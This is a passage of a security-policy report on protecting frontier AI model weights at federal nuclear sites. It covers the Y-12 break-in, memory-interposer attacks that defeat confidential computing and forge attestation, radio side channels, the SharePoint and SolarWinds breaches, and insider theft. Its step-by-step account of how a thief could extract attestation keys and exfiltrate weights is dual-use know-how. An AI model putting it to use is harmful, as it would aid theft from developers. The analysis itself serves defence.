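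The sensors had worked, but the alarm was of little use until someone acted on it. A 20-minute response would be too slow to stop the burglary in the example, even with perfect detection, because the burglar needs only 12 minutes in all.

### Why the equipment and the oversight failed

A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of order for about six months. The investigators also found a broken feature in another device, which they described only vaguely for security reasons. They thought that if the feature had been working, the guards would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Staff had tested only whether the device sent a signal, and nobody knew how long the feature had been broken.

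The department required work on "critical" equipment to begin within 24 hours. Pantex rated its cameras critical, but Y-12 gave its cameras a lower repair priority. While equipment at Y-12 was out of service, the contractor relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to check where an alarm had gone off. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs while these measures were in place.

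Splitting security between two contractors made matters worse, with one running the fences, sensors and cameras and the other supplying the guards. Maintenance staff had to install $85 million of security improvements as well as repair existing equipment, so the repair backlog grew. Under pressure to cut costs, the guards' employer had ended nightly patrols inside the site. When NNSA built the uranium building, completed in 2008, it also left out an additional barrier around it. Some officials blamed the budget, while one considered the barrier unnecessary given the building's other security features.

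Headquarters saw little of this because its information about Y-12 came from quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. Senior NNSA officials regarded the site as one of the better performers. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a federal review concluded that Y-12 would very probably detect intruders, but the DOE Office of Inspector General noted that the review covered only the alarm system.

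### What changed at Y-12

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours and began repairing them, but one repaired camera failed again within days. It also worked to reduce false alarms and started adding barriers around the uranium building. NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the rest of the site, and asked that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. The guards' employer cancelled plans to cut 70 jobs.

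On August 29, a month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a test for the guards in one of their patrol vehicles, a day before they were due to take it. The test and its answers had reached many of them, including captains and lieutenants, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). The investigators found no evidence that the guards' employer meant to cheat but doubted the testimony of staff who denied it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the inspectors had to rewrite the test, which suggests how difficult it is to assess guards who know in advance what they will be tested on.

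The protesters' success is weak evidence about the risk of theft, because they did not get into the building, did not try to hide once they reached it, and took no uranium. The building's walls and the armed force never faced a serious attack, and one failure in 2012 cannot show how often guarded sites fail today. It does show that a site assigned the highest grade of protection can fall far short of it for months without headquarters noticing. Stricter rules would not have been enough, since the guards were already breaking existing rules on cameras and radios. The 2021 order now requires fixed cameras for checking perimeter alarms, yearly performance tests, and, when equipment breaks, substitutes that produce the same response, but these measures still depend on people carrying them out.

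Less famous incidents at Y-12 are closer than the 2012 break-in to what a thief of model weights would try. The Inspector General's list of earlier cases includes one in which 16 foreign construction workers used false documents to enter the site repeatedly in the 2000s. In another case, an employee of Oak Ridge National Laboratory brought an unapproved laptop into a limited area. Staff took six days to report it, and investigators found that people might have improperly brought in as many as 37 more. A data center also has a large construction workforce, and a thief could use a laptop or small device to copy files.

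### What a federal perimeter adds to a commercial one

Good commercial data centers already have fences, round-the-clock guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and locked cages around the machines. No general federal rule requires these measures, and the American Security Project found that few of the rules for privately owned infrastructure set minimum physical protections for the data centers that infrastructure uses. Security at a private site depends on its operator and customers. In a survey the group cites, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measured concern rather than break-ins, which operators rarely report.

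Against burglary, the main advantage of a protective force is its response time. Guards at a commercial building may have to wait for the police to deal with armed intruders, whereas DOE's guards are armed and already on site. In the example, a force that arrived in 4 minutes would catch the burglar even if it missed the perimeter alarm. A private operator could get much the same protection by putting stronger doors between the last sensor and the servers, or by hiring its own armed guards. Burglary is also a poor way to steal weights from a company that encrypts its drives properly.

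Covert entry is a more realistic threat. The American Security Project reports that security firms have exposed a range of actors who got into data centers without permission, and it considers rival countries the most likely and most capable of them. A second fence does little to stop someone posing as a technician. Clearances, escorts, bans on electronic devices and exit searches do more, but DOE combines all of them only in its higher-security areas. Even there, the radiation detectors at the exits are designed to catch theft of nuclear material and would not react to a storage drive, so guards would have to find it with a metal detector, an X-ray machine or a hand search.

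A company can ban devices, search its staff and escort visitors on private land, but it cannot grant its employees a federal clearance. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires even a background check for people with access to AI data centers. A government site that supplied clearances would therefore add something a company cannot provide itself. The terms at Savannah River suggest that the site would issue only badges, which would add an identity check that a good commercial operator already performs.

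The advantage is greatest against sabotage. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment at data centers with homemade explosives. It expects Americans, rather than foreign agents, to carry out most physical attacks inside the United States. A wide perimeter with vehicle barriers keeps such attackers farther from the equipment, but drones can fly over it. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. DOE sites may use counter-drone equipment if a federal security official approves it under the relevant law, while private owners generally lack this authority. None of this protects water and power supplies beyond the fence, and a saboteur could shut down the data center by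 attacking them.

These defenses keep the computers running but do not make the weights harder to steal. A federal perimeter makes it noticeably harder for thieves to get in only if the tenant gets at least the controls of a limited area and the guards respond to the tenant's alarms.

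## Physical attacks on AI chips and confidential computing

Encrypting a data center's storage drives protects the model weights only while they are on the drives. The chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who can reach a running server may be able to read them, or the keys that unlock them. To prevent this, chip makers offer confidential computing, a set of features that keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. In 2025, academic researchers defeated several versions of it with cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. These attacks are the strongest technical argument for guarding AI chips, because each requires opening a machine.

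### What confidential computing protects

An ordinary server's administrator can read everything in its memory, and so can a hacker who takes over an administrator's account. Confidential computing creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts that area's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of memory, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents.

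Nvidia has extended confidential computing to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computation in running AI models. Its Blackwell hardware also encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

These features matter most when the owner of the weights does not run the data center. At Savannah River, for example, Amentum might run the building for an AI developer. Confidential computing could keep the developer's weights from Amentum's administrators and from anyone who hacked their accounts.

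The developer has to know that the protection is on before sending anything. Attestation supplies the evidence in four steps:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads at startup.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint with an attestation key, which derives from a secret inside the chip.
3. The developer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
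4. If the report is genuine and the software is the expected version, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid attestation report is meant to prove that a genuine chip is running the expected software with its protections on. It doesn't prove which organization manages the machine, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*, or whether anyone has opened the case. The scheme also depends on the attestation key staying secret, because anyone who steals the key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine.

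### Three attacks on server memory

All three of the 2025 attacks used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Protections defeated | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX |
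| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that they built the equipment for it from second-hand electronics. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, which left open whether newer machines were safe.

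*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, both of which use DDR5. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and had full trusted status. Intel's reply, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected products.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could build the team's version for less than $1,000, which is the whole budget of an OC1 attacker, the weakest category on RAND's scale. The attack is harder than that budget suggests, because it also requires considerable skill and control of the server's operating system. But confidential computing is supposed to work even when an attacker controls the operating system.

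Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the traffic can infer a secret from repetitions, so the researchers did not have to break the encryption algorithm. Chuang and colleagues trace this weakness to a change that let Intel protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in its earlier design for personal computers.

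### How the attacks reach Nvidia's GPUs

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protections, although the researchers did not break the encryption on the GPU itself. They combined forged Intel reports with a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer, so their own machine passed the checks while running its work without protection. One of the applications they defeated gives users access to a language model.

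The weakness carries over to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, they depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate GPU memory and verify code. If a developer releases decryption keys to any machine that passes attestation, a thief with a forged report could receive the keys and run the model on an unprotected machine. The researchers did not demonstrate this with a frontier model's weights, but their results show how to defeat the attestation that should prevent it.

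A thief might also physically probe the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting model weights, warns that this could recover the weights unencrypted even with confidential computing on. It should be harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because GPU memory is sealed in the same package as the processor and can't be unplugged.

### The vendors leave physical security to the site

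Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as flaws it had to fix. Intel said it had never promised that its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability. It suggested an integrity feature on newer Xeons that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. That feature detects altered memory, so it would do little against WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory.

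AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail either. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD sometimes makes exceptions, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for another attack that needs physical access. But Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change the memory encryption on existing processors, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

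The vendors' position is reasonable given that they designed these features for data centers, where they expected the operator to control who touches the machines. Intel advises customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Thiergart and colleagues warn that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which a developer defending against a foreign intelligence service cannot ignore.

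### What guards add to the cryptography

Confidential computing protects weights from a remote intruder who controls the server's software, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Guards help prevent that tampering. Because an interposer is cheap, most of the attacker's difficulty lies in reaching the machine and working on it unnoticed, and a good perimeter can make this considerably harder. An intruder who has already taken over the operating system must then carry out a physical attack as well, which adds to the work of the remote one.

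A commercial data center with guards and locked cages provides much of the same benefit as a federal site. Chuang and colleagues report that users of confidential computing have responded to TEE.fail by checking that their machines are in secure cloud facilities. A federal site adds protection only to the extent that it is stricter than those facilities.

Guards also cannot stop an attacker from buying a similar server, extracting its attestation key in private and passing the server off as one inside the data center. To prevent this, the developer needs a list of the processors in guarded buildings and must refuse to send keys to any others.

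Sakurai proposes a way to maintain such a list. The organization that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the developer compares the certificate with the attestation report. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers one to cloud providers.

These certificates identify the organization rather than the building. If someone carried a certified server out of the data center, it would still pass the check until the organization revoked its certificate. The list is reliable only if the organization controls the machines on it, so both certificates and guards are necessary. Any operator can issue the certificates, on federal land or elsewhere.

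### Technicians are already inside

Sakurai's proposal explicitly excludes attackers who can touch the organization's own machines. Data center technicians have this access because their work includes opening servers and replacing failed parts, and guards let them in after checking their badges.

The attacks would suit someone in that position. WireTap's key extraction took no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and work of that length could pass for a repair. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Battering RAM's inventors as saying that their device turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", so checking the server's behavior soon after the repair might find nothing wrong.

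Searching technicians on the way out would catch stolen drives but could miss an Intel attestation key, which is only 32 bytes and fits on a scrap of paper. With a key from a certified machine, a thief could impersonate that machine from elsewhere until the organization revoked the machine's certificate. The thief would still need to get the encrypted weights. An air gap would help protect them, because the impersonating machine could not connect to the developer's systems to request them.

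The useful controls are close to the servers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend having two people present in the most sensitive areas, with the second person knowing enough to recognize an unauthorized part. At Y-12 in 2012, guards mistook the protesters' hammering for maintenance, and a thief who is actually doing maintenance would be even harder to notice. The operator can also inspect memory modules before installing them, which helps against tampering before delivery too.

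Even perfect control over physical access would not stop some attacks on confidential computing. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. It works every time and needs no physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, cites another software-only attack, which extracts the secret behind the attestation key from an older AMD server processor. An intruder with remote control of the host can attempt such attacks from anywhere, so the operator has to keep the software updated even at a guarded site.

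### How distance weakens a signal

An attacker who exploits side channels may not have to open the server, because a chip's radio emissions and power consumption change with the calculations it performs. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such emissions and for its standards on containing them. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes two TEMPEST measures, metal shielding around rooms or equipment and filters on power lines.

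Distance helps protect against listeners because radio waves weaken as they spread out. If a source radiates power P equally in all directions, the power passing through each square meter at distance r is P/(4πr²). Moving a listener from 10 meters to 1 kilometer away makes r 100 times larger, so the signal becomes 100², or 10,000, times weaker.

The table applies this rule to the plots on offer, assuming that each plot is square, the data center is in the middle, and the listener stays outside the boundary.

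| Distance from the source | Times weaker than at 10 meters |
|---|---|
| 100 meters | 100 |
| 270 meters (larger parcel of Oak Ridge's Site Area A) | About 730 |
| 675 meters (a 450-acre lease at Savannah River) | About 4,600 |
| 1 kilometer | 10,000 |

The rule applies to open space. Walls and hills weaken the signal further. Below roughly 5 megahertz, a listener 10 meters away is so close relative to the wavelength that the signal initially falls faster with distance than the rule predicts.

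An attacker can make up for some of the signal lost over distance by using a better antenna or listening for longer. If a signal repeats exactly and the background noise is random, averaging 10,000 repetitions makes up for a signal that is 10,000 times weaker. A recording that takes one second at 10 meters would then take almost three hours at 1 kilometer. Real signals rarely meet these conditions, especially with thousands of chips running at once, but a state could leave a hidden receiver in place for months.

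Shielding can substitute for distance. A metal enclosure that weakens emissions by a factor of 10,000 gives the same protection at 10 meters as open space does at 1 kilometer. A developer with a small commercial plot could therefore match a large federal site by paying for better shielding. The federal site may still need less shielding, and patrols might find a receiver on the surrounding land.

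Distance protects much less against signals that travel along cables or pipes, because these guide the signal instead of letting it spread. Suppose a power cable halves a signal's strength every 500 meters. After 1 kilometer, a quarter of the signal would remain, compared with a ten-thousandth of the radio signal. An attacker could tap the cable beyond the fence, where the guards have no authority. Filters on the power supply address this, as does replacing copper network cables with optical fiber, which does not conduct electrical signals.

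### What AI chips are known to leak

There is little public evidence on how much information AI chips leak through radio emissions or power consumption. IAPS judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that exploit these leaks, and adds that manufacturers' secrecy about their designs makes independent research difficult. The same secrecy limited *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which examined the GPU's security features. Only one component of the system was open source, so the paper's account of some of the others is speculative.

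The judgment is plausible, but it doesn't establish that anyone could recover a frontier model's weights from outside a building, or how close a listener would have to be. Without measurements, nobody can say whether 270 meters at Oak Ridge is ample or far too little.

Attackers are unlikely to steal weights directly through emissions because the files are so large. At 1,000 bits per second, two terabytes would take about 500 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. IAPS gives encryption keys as an example of what attackers look for in side channels, and someone who has already copied the encrypted weights by another route could use a stolen key to decrypt them. Storing keys in well-shielded hardware and changing them often may therefore matter more than shielding every GPU.

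Attackers can exploit other side channels by running a program on the same machines as the victim's instead of measuring emissions, so distance makes no difference. *GPUBreach* (2026) cites studies of leaks through the links between Nvidia GPUs and of software that steals details of a model running on the same GPU. A developer can largely avoid the problem by not sharing its GPUs with other customers and by controlling what code runs on them.

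### Building the protection into the chip

Better hardware could make the security of the weights less dependent on guards. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Such a module might, for example, erase its keys if someone tried to open it, which would protect the weights from a technician as well as a burglar.

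Several projects from 2026 try to keep usable weights out of exposed memory. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design that decrypts them inside the chip just before use. It shows the need for this by recovering all the weights of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson, a computer for robots and other devices, without exploiting any flaw. It projects that the design would run at 98.4% of the memory's peak speed. The design is meant for small devices, though, and the paper does not show that it works across the thousands of GPUs in a data center.

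*CloakLM* is more relevant to data centers. It breaks up the weights and shuffles them in GPU memory so that a raw copy is difficult to use. This could make it harder to steal the weights by physical probing, but a thief who also learned the arrangement could put them back in order.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more radical approach, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. With no file to copy over a network, a thief would have to take a chip and work out the weights from its structure. The developer could not update the model without making new chips, a serious drawback while companies replace their best models every few months.

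Newer security designs do not necessarily cover physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), which extends attestation to the properties of large AI models, also leaves memory interposers and GPU swapping out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to control access to their own memory without relying on the main processor, and to resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. They warn that these features take years to develop and that customers must request them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. A data center that opens on federal land before those chips exist will depend on guards and close supervision of technicians to keep interposers out.

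## Remote intrusion and the 2025 breach of the nuclear security agency

Guards and close supervision can keep a tampering device out of a server, but they don't stop a hacker working over the internet. NNSA, the agency negotiating the lease at Savannah River, owns some of the most heavily guarded buildings in the United States, but in July 2025 hackers got into its computers through flaws in an office program. Suspected Russian spies had already got in through a routine software update in 2020.

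### How hackers reached NNSA through SharePoint

SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents. Customers can use it in Microsoft's cloud or install it on their own "on-premises" servers. The 2025 flaws affected only on-premises servers, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

The attackers combined two flaws, one that let them pose as a legitimate user and another that let them run their own code on the server. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by ProPublica, said attackers could read everything in SharePoint, including file systems and internal settings. The attackers needed only a vulnerable server reachable over the internet.

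Microsoft found that hackers were exploiting SharePoint by July 7. It released a patch on July 8, but the hackers got around it. On July 18 the attacks reached the Energy Department, and on July 19 Microsoft issued stronger fixes. The department therefore faced a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a working fix. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told organizations that couldn't turn on a malware-scanning feature to disconnect their public-facing servers.

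Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the attacks to three groups. Microsoft considers two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, to be Chinese state actors. The third, Storm-2603, is based in China and used the flaws to spread ransomware. The victims included hundreds of companies and government agencies.

The department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed the NNSA breach, as Cyber Daily reported in *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The department said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems" and that it was restoring them all. Dietderich told ProPublica that the department knew of no compromised sensitive or classified information "at this time". An unnamed person cited in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint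 Hack* (2025) said the same, and added that the hackers had compromised other parts of the department too.

The department attributed the limited damage partly to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud. The vulnerable servers were the ones it ran itself, and the documents it kept in Microsoft's data centers were safe from these flaws. Who owned the land therefore had little to do with the outcome, though this doesn't mean that commercial clouds are safer in general.

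### What is known about the Kansas City plant

The trade publication CSO later reported that the hackers had breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, which Honeywell runs for NNSA and which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. A source told CSO that federal responders, including staff from the National Security Agency (NSA), were at the plant by early August. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* reproduces long extracts from CSO's report.

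Accounts differ on when the hackers got in. Slashdot puts the intrusion in August, while ExecutiveBiz's *Hackers Exploit Microsoft SharePoint Flaws to Breach KCNSC* gives July 18, the date the department said the attacks began affecting it. The plant had no reliable fix to install on July 18, but by August one had been available for almost two weeks, so a breach then would look more like ordinary neglect. The July date is better documented, but the department's statement covered the whole department and did not mention Kansas City.

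Accounts of the breach also differ on who was responsible. A source involved in the investigation blamed a Russian group. The security firm Resecurity thought that Chinese groups had developed the attack and that Russian criminals had reused it once it was public. If Resecurity is right, a technique that took a state's resources to develop became available to much weaker attackers within weeks.

The breach stayed within the plant's office systems, according to ExecutiveBiz. Outside specialists inferred that an air gap or other isolation probably protected the production machines. Génération-NT reported in *Une usine de composants des armes nucléaires américaine piratée via une faille* that NNSA had investigated and found no loss of sensitive or classified information. Experts cautioned that even unclassified files, such as manufacturing tolerances and supplier lists, could be very valuable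 to an adversary.

### The SolarWinds compromise of 2020

The earlier attack began at SolarWinds, a company whose software many government agencies and large businesses used. The attackers hid a backdoor in what looked like routine updates, so customers who installed the updates gave them access. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, described the operation to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. About 18,000 organizations installed the backdoor, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion.

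The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted its controllers for instructions, which included copying emails, documents and certificates, and spreading to other machines. Because the malware made the first connection from inside the network, blocking uninvited connections from outside would not have stopped it. According to Nevo, the attackers had undetected access for about 14 months. He attributed the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, though Russia denied involvement.

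NNSA was among the victims, and E&E News' *'This is bad.' Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* relayed a report that the campaign had also reached the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories. A spokeswoman said in the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected essential national security functions. The department had disconnected the vulnerable software. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) cited one person familiar with the matter who said the hack affected unclassified systems.

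### A different network, not a different fence

A nuclear site can have office computers and classified ones in the same building, behind the same guards. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed, air-gapped networks, while the unclassified research and support systems around them do not. A hacker who takes over an office server can try to break into every machine the server can reach. To cross an air gap, the hacker needs someone to carry malware across, perhaps a contractor who doesn't know it is on the laptop.

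A tenant's model weights would be unclassified and in commercial use. Unless the lease or the developer required something stricter, the weights would normally be on the kind of network that hackers entered in 2020 and 2025, however well the government guarded the building.

There is strong evidence that fences made no difference to these attacks, because the department confirmed both breaches and how the hackers got in is well documented. The evidence that an air gap stopped them is weaker. The department made its main statements within days of discovering each breach, and both statements left room for later findings. Nevo notes that governments often keep the contents of stolen files secret and that companies often play down their losses. The SharePoint hackers may never have tried to reach classified systems, since at least one group wanted ransom money. SolarWinds is a better test of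 the air gap because the attackers were patient spies with months to explore, but the public still has to rely on the department's account of the result.

In a similar breach in November 2026, hackers got into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies use to analyze public information, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). Officials said the breach had not disrupted classified systems, which generally have no internet connection. The breached system needed one because the analysts who use it rely on outside websites.

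A federal site might still deter a remote attacker. CSIS argues that a government could mistake the theft of commercial AI secrets near nuclear systems for reconnaissance of the weapons, and retaliate more harshly than it otherwise would. A cautious rival would have to weigh that risk. But the prospect of retaliation did not keep hackers out of NNSA itself, and a tenant's separate commercial network would look less like a nuclear target. CSIS also warns that an intrusion aimed at a company could yield intelligence about nearby nuclear work.

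### How a remote thief would take the weights

Nevo divides a cyberattack into getting into the network, moving through it, overcoming the protections on the weights, and staying undetected. No publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model has happened this way, so the examples in the table come from attacks on other targets.

| Step | What the thief does | Example from another attack | When location matters |
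|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Takes over one connected machine or account | SharePoint servers, 2025 | Only if the network has no outside connection |
| Credentials | Copies passwords, keys or certificates that open other machines | Certificates in the SolarWinds campaign | Only if logging in also requires being in the building |
| Reach to storage | Uses an administrator's powers to read the weights or the keys that decrypt them | Air Force Cloud One, 2026 | Only if those powers work solely from consoles inside the building |
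| Transfer out | Sends the files to a machine outside | Bulk copying in the SolarWinds campaign | Only if the thief has to carry out a storage device |

In July 2026 the United States and more than a dozen allies warned of a Russian campaign that exploited a flaw in email systems. Lyngaas (2026), in *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear*, reported that victims only had to open a message, without clicking on anything. The attack could copy three months of their email and the organization's entire directory. The security firm Proofpoint said the targets included email servers at US nuclear installations. A directory would help someone trying to steal model weights identify the staff who manage storage.

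The thief next needs an account with more access. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, which used compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys (codes that let one program use another) to collect sensitive data. On the network, a thief with valid credentials looks like an employee at work. Badge checks at the gate would not expose the thief unless the operator compared logins with the record of who was in the building.

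An intruder gains the most from an account that controls the whole system. Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, runs on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* cited a source who said that intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach Cloud One's control plane, the software that manages all the other machines. All of Reuters' sources were anonymous, the Air Force would not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen anything.

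In an AI data center, someone with similar control might start a new machine, load the model onto it as if to serve customers, and let the system decrypt the weights. Confidential computing may still help, as long as the intruder can't change the checks a machine must pass to receive the keys.

Finally, the thief has to move terabytes without anyone noticing. An intruder with 14 months, the estimate for SolarWinds, could send two terabytes at 0.43 megabits per second. An AI service sending 100,000 users 50 tokens per second each, at about four bytes per token, would produce 160 megabits per second of ordinary traffic, and the stolen data would add less than 0.3%. The operator could still catch the transfer by checking where the data goes. A limit on outbound traffic would help more on a quiet network than on a busy public service.

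A secure location helps against a remote intrusion only if the operator has made some step of the attack depend on being in the building. For example, the operator could require two people at a guarded console to approve any export of the model weights. A hacker abroad would then need help from inside, which guards and badge checks would make harder to get. The operator would also have to build the system so that nobody could bypass the console remotely.

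### What AI does to the price of a break-in

The SolarWinds attackers were active in more than 200 organizations and controlled each intrusion by hand, which Nevo took as a sign of how much they were willing to invest. Labor is also part of RAND's scale of attackers, which runs from one person at OC1 to 1,000 specialists at OC5. Software that finds flaws, writes attack code or searches a network could therefore give a small group abilities that once required a large staff.

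Officials believe the hackers behind the November breach of the intelligence agencies used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer made public in July 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by WSOC-TV. Researchers have linked the tool to attacks on businesses around the world. The news accounts do not estimate how much work it saved the hackers. Reuters reported particular concern about cloud networks, which give AI models many places to look for weaknesses, but did not report that the Cloud One hackers had used AI.

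Attackers can also make more attempts when each one costs less. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting in at least once, and one who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from the ones they catch. Still, a remote attacker risks little by failing compared with a burglar, who risks arrest every time. Police do sometimes catch hackers. Thai authorities arrested an alleged member of the group behind the Russian email campaign, and he has since appeared in court in Boston, but this was possible only because he was in a country willing to extradite him.

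AI does much less to get a person past an armed guard. It might help an intruder forge a work order or study a site's routines, but someone still has to go there. Suppose that AI makes remote attacks cheaper but leaves the cost of physical entry unchanged. The cheapest-route test shows how this changes the value of a fence. In the earlier example, the operator has raised the cost of both remote intrusion and insider recruitment to 30, an attack through the supply chain costs 20, and the federal site raises the cost of physical entry from 10 to 50.

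| Cost of remote attack | Attacker's lowest cost, physical at 10 | Attacker's lowest cost, physical at 50 | Gain from the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (before AI) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 (AI halves it) | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 (AI cuts it to a third) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 (AI cuts it to a fifth) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The fence is equally strong in the first and last rows of the table, but in the last row the attacker has no reason to approach it. A developer with a connected data center and a limited budget should therefore put any additional money into network security, unless it is worried about sabotage.

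If a data center has a real air gap, however, AI can't make it easier to break in over the internet, so the thief still needs an insider, a supplier or a device in the building. In the earlier example of a planted device, the remote step took 4 units of effort and the physical step took 6, for a total of 10. If AI cuts the remote step to 1, the total falls to 7, but a perimeter that adds 20 to the physical step still raises the total by the full 20, to 27.

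### Whether AI helps the defenders as much

Defenders can use the same tools. Artex began as an aid to cyberdefense, and a developer can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own network before outsiders have access to the model. Dnews reports in *Νέα κυβερνοεπίθεση σε CIA και το Γραφείο του Διευθυντή των Εθνικών Πληροφοριών* that US officials say AI is already finding software flaws that need urgent repair. If AI tools eventually help defenders find and fix most of the serious flaws before anyone exploits them, remote attacks could become more expensive than they were before AI.

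AI companies have many security weaknesses to fix. In 2024 Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and noted that the basic software inside GPUs usually goes unaudited. Some widely used tools came with a warning that they were not meant for secure environments. Some governments also have an advantage in finding flaws. Nevo says that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its hackers.

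Systems can remain vulnerable after a flaw is found because fixes take time to develop and install. Microsoft took 11 days to get from its first SharePoint patch to the stronger fixes, and each customer still had to install them. Repairs can also interrupt work. In November 2026 an NSA network for classified information went offline during urgent patching of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, according to CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*. Dnews reported that officials did not attribute the outage to an attack. Disruption after the Cloud One breach, in turn, blocked updates to applications just as companies across the industry were disclosing serious new flaws.

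An AI data center should be easier to defend than a whole government department because its operator can limit the software it runs, expose only a few services to the internet and rehearse urgent repairs. If these measures, with AI's help, doubled the cost of the remote attack in the table's last row from 6 to 12, the federal site would again add protection, but only 2 units. For the site to add the full 10, the operator would have to raise the remote cost to at least 20.

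## Insiders at Google and at an Air National Guard base

Insiders already have the passwords that a hacker would have to steal. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's confidential files for almost a year. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a top secret clearance, leaked classified documents from a guarded military base for about as long. Neither took model weights, but both got past the kinds of controls that a data center operator would rely on.

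### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, which gave him access to confidential designs. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes considerable security at the company. Guards patrolled the campus, employees scanned badges to enter, and some floors were open only to certain staff. Google also logged file transfers and compared logins with badge scans, so that an employee who seemed to be in two places at once would set off an alert.

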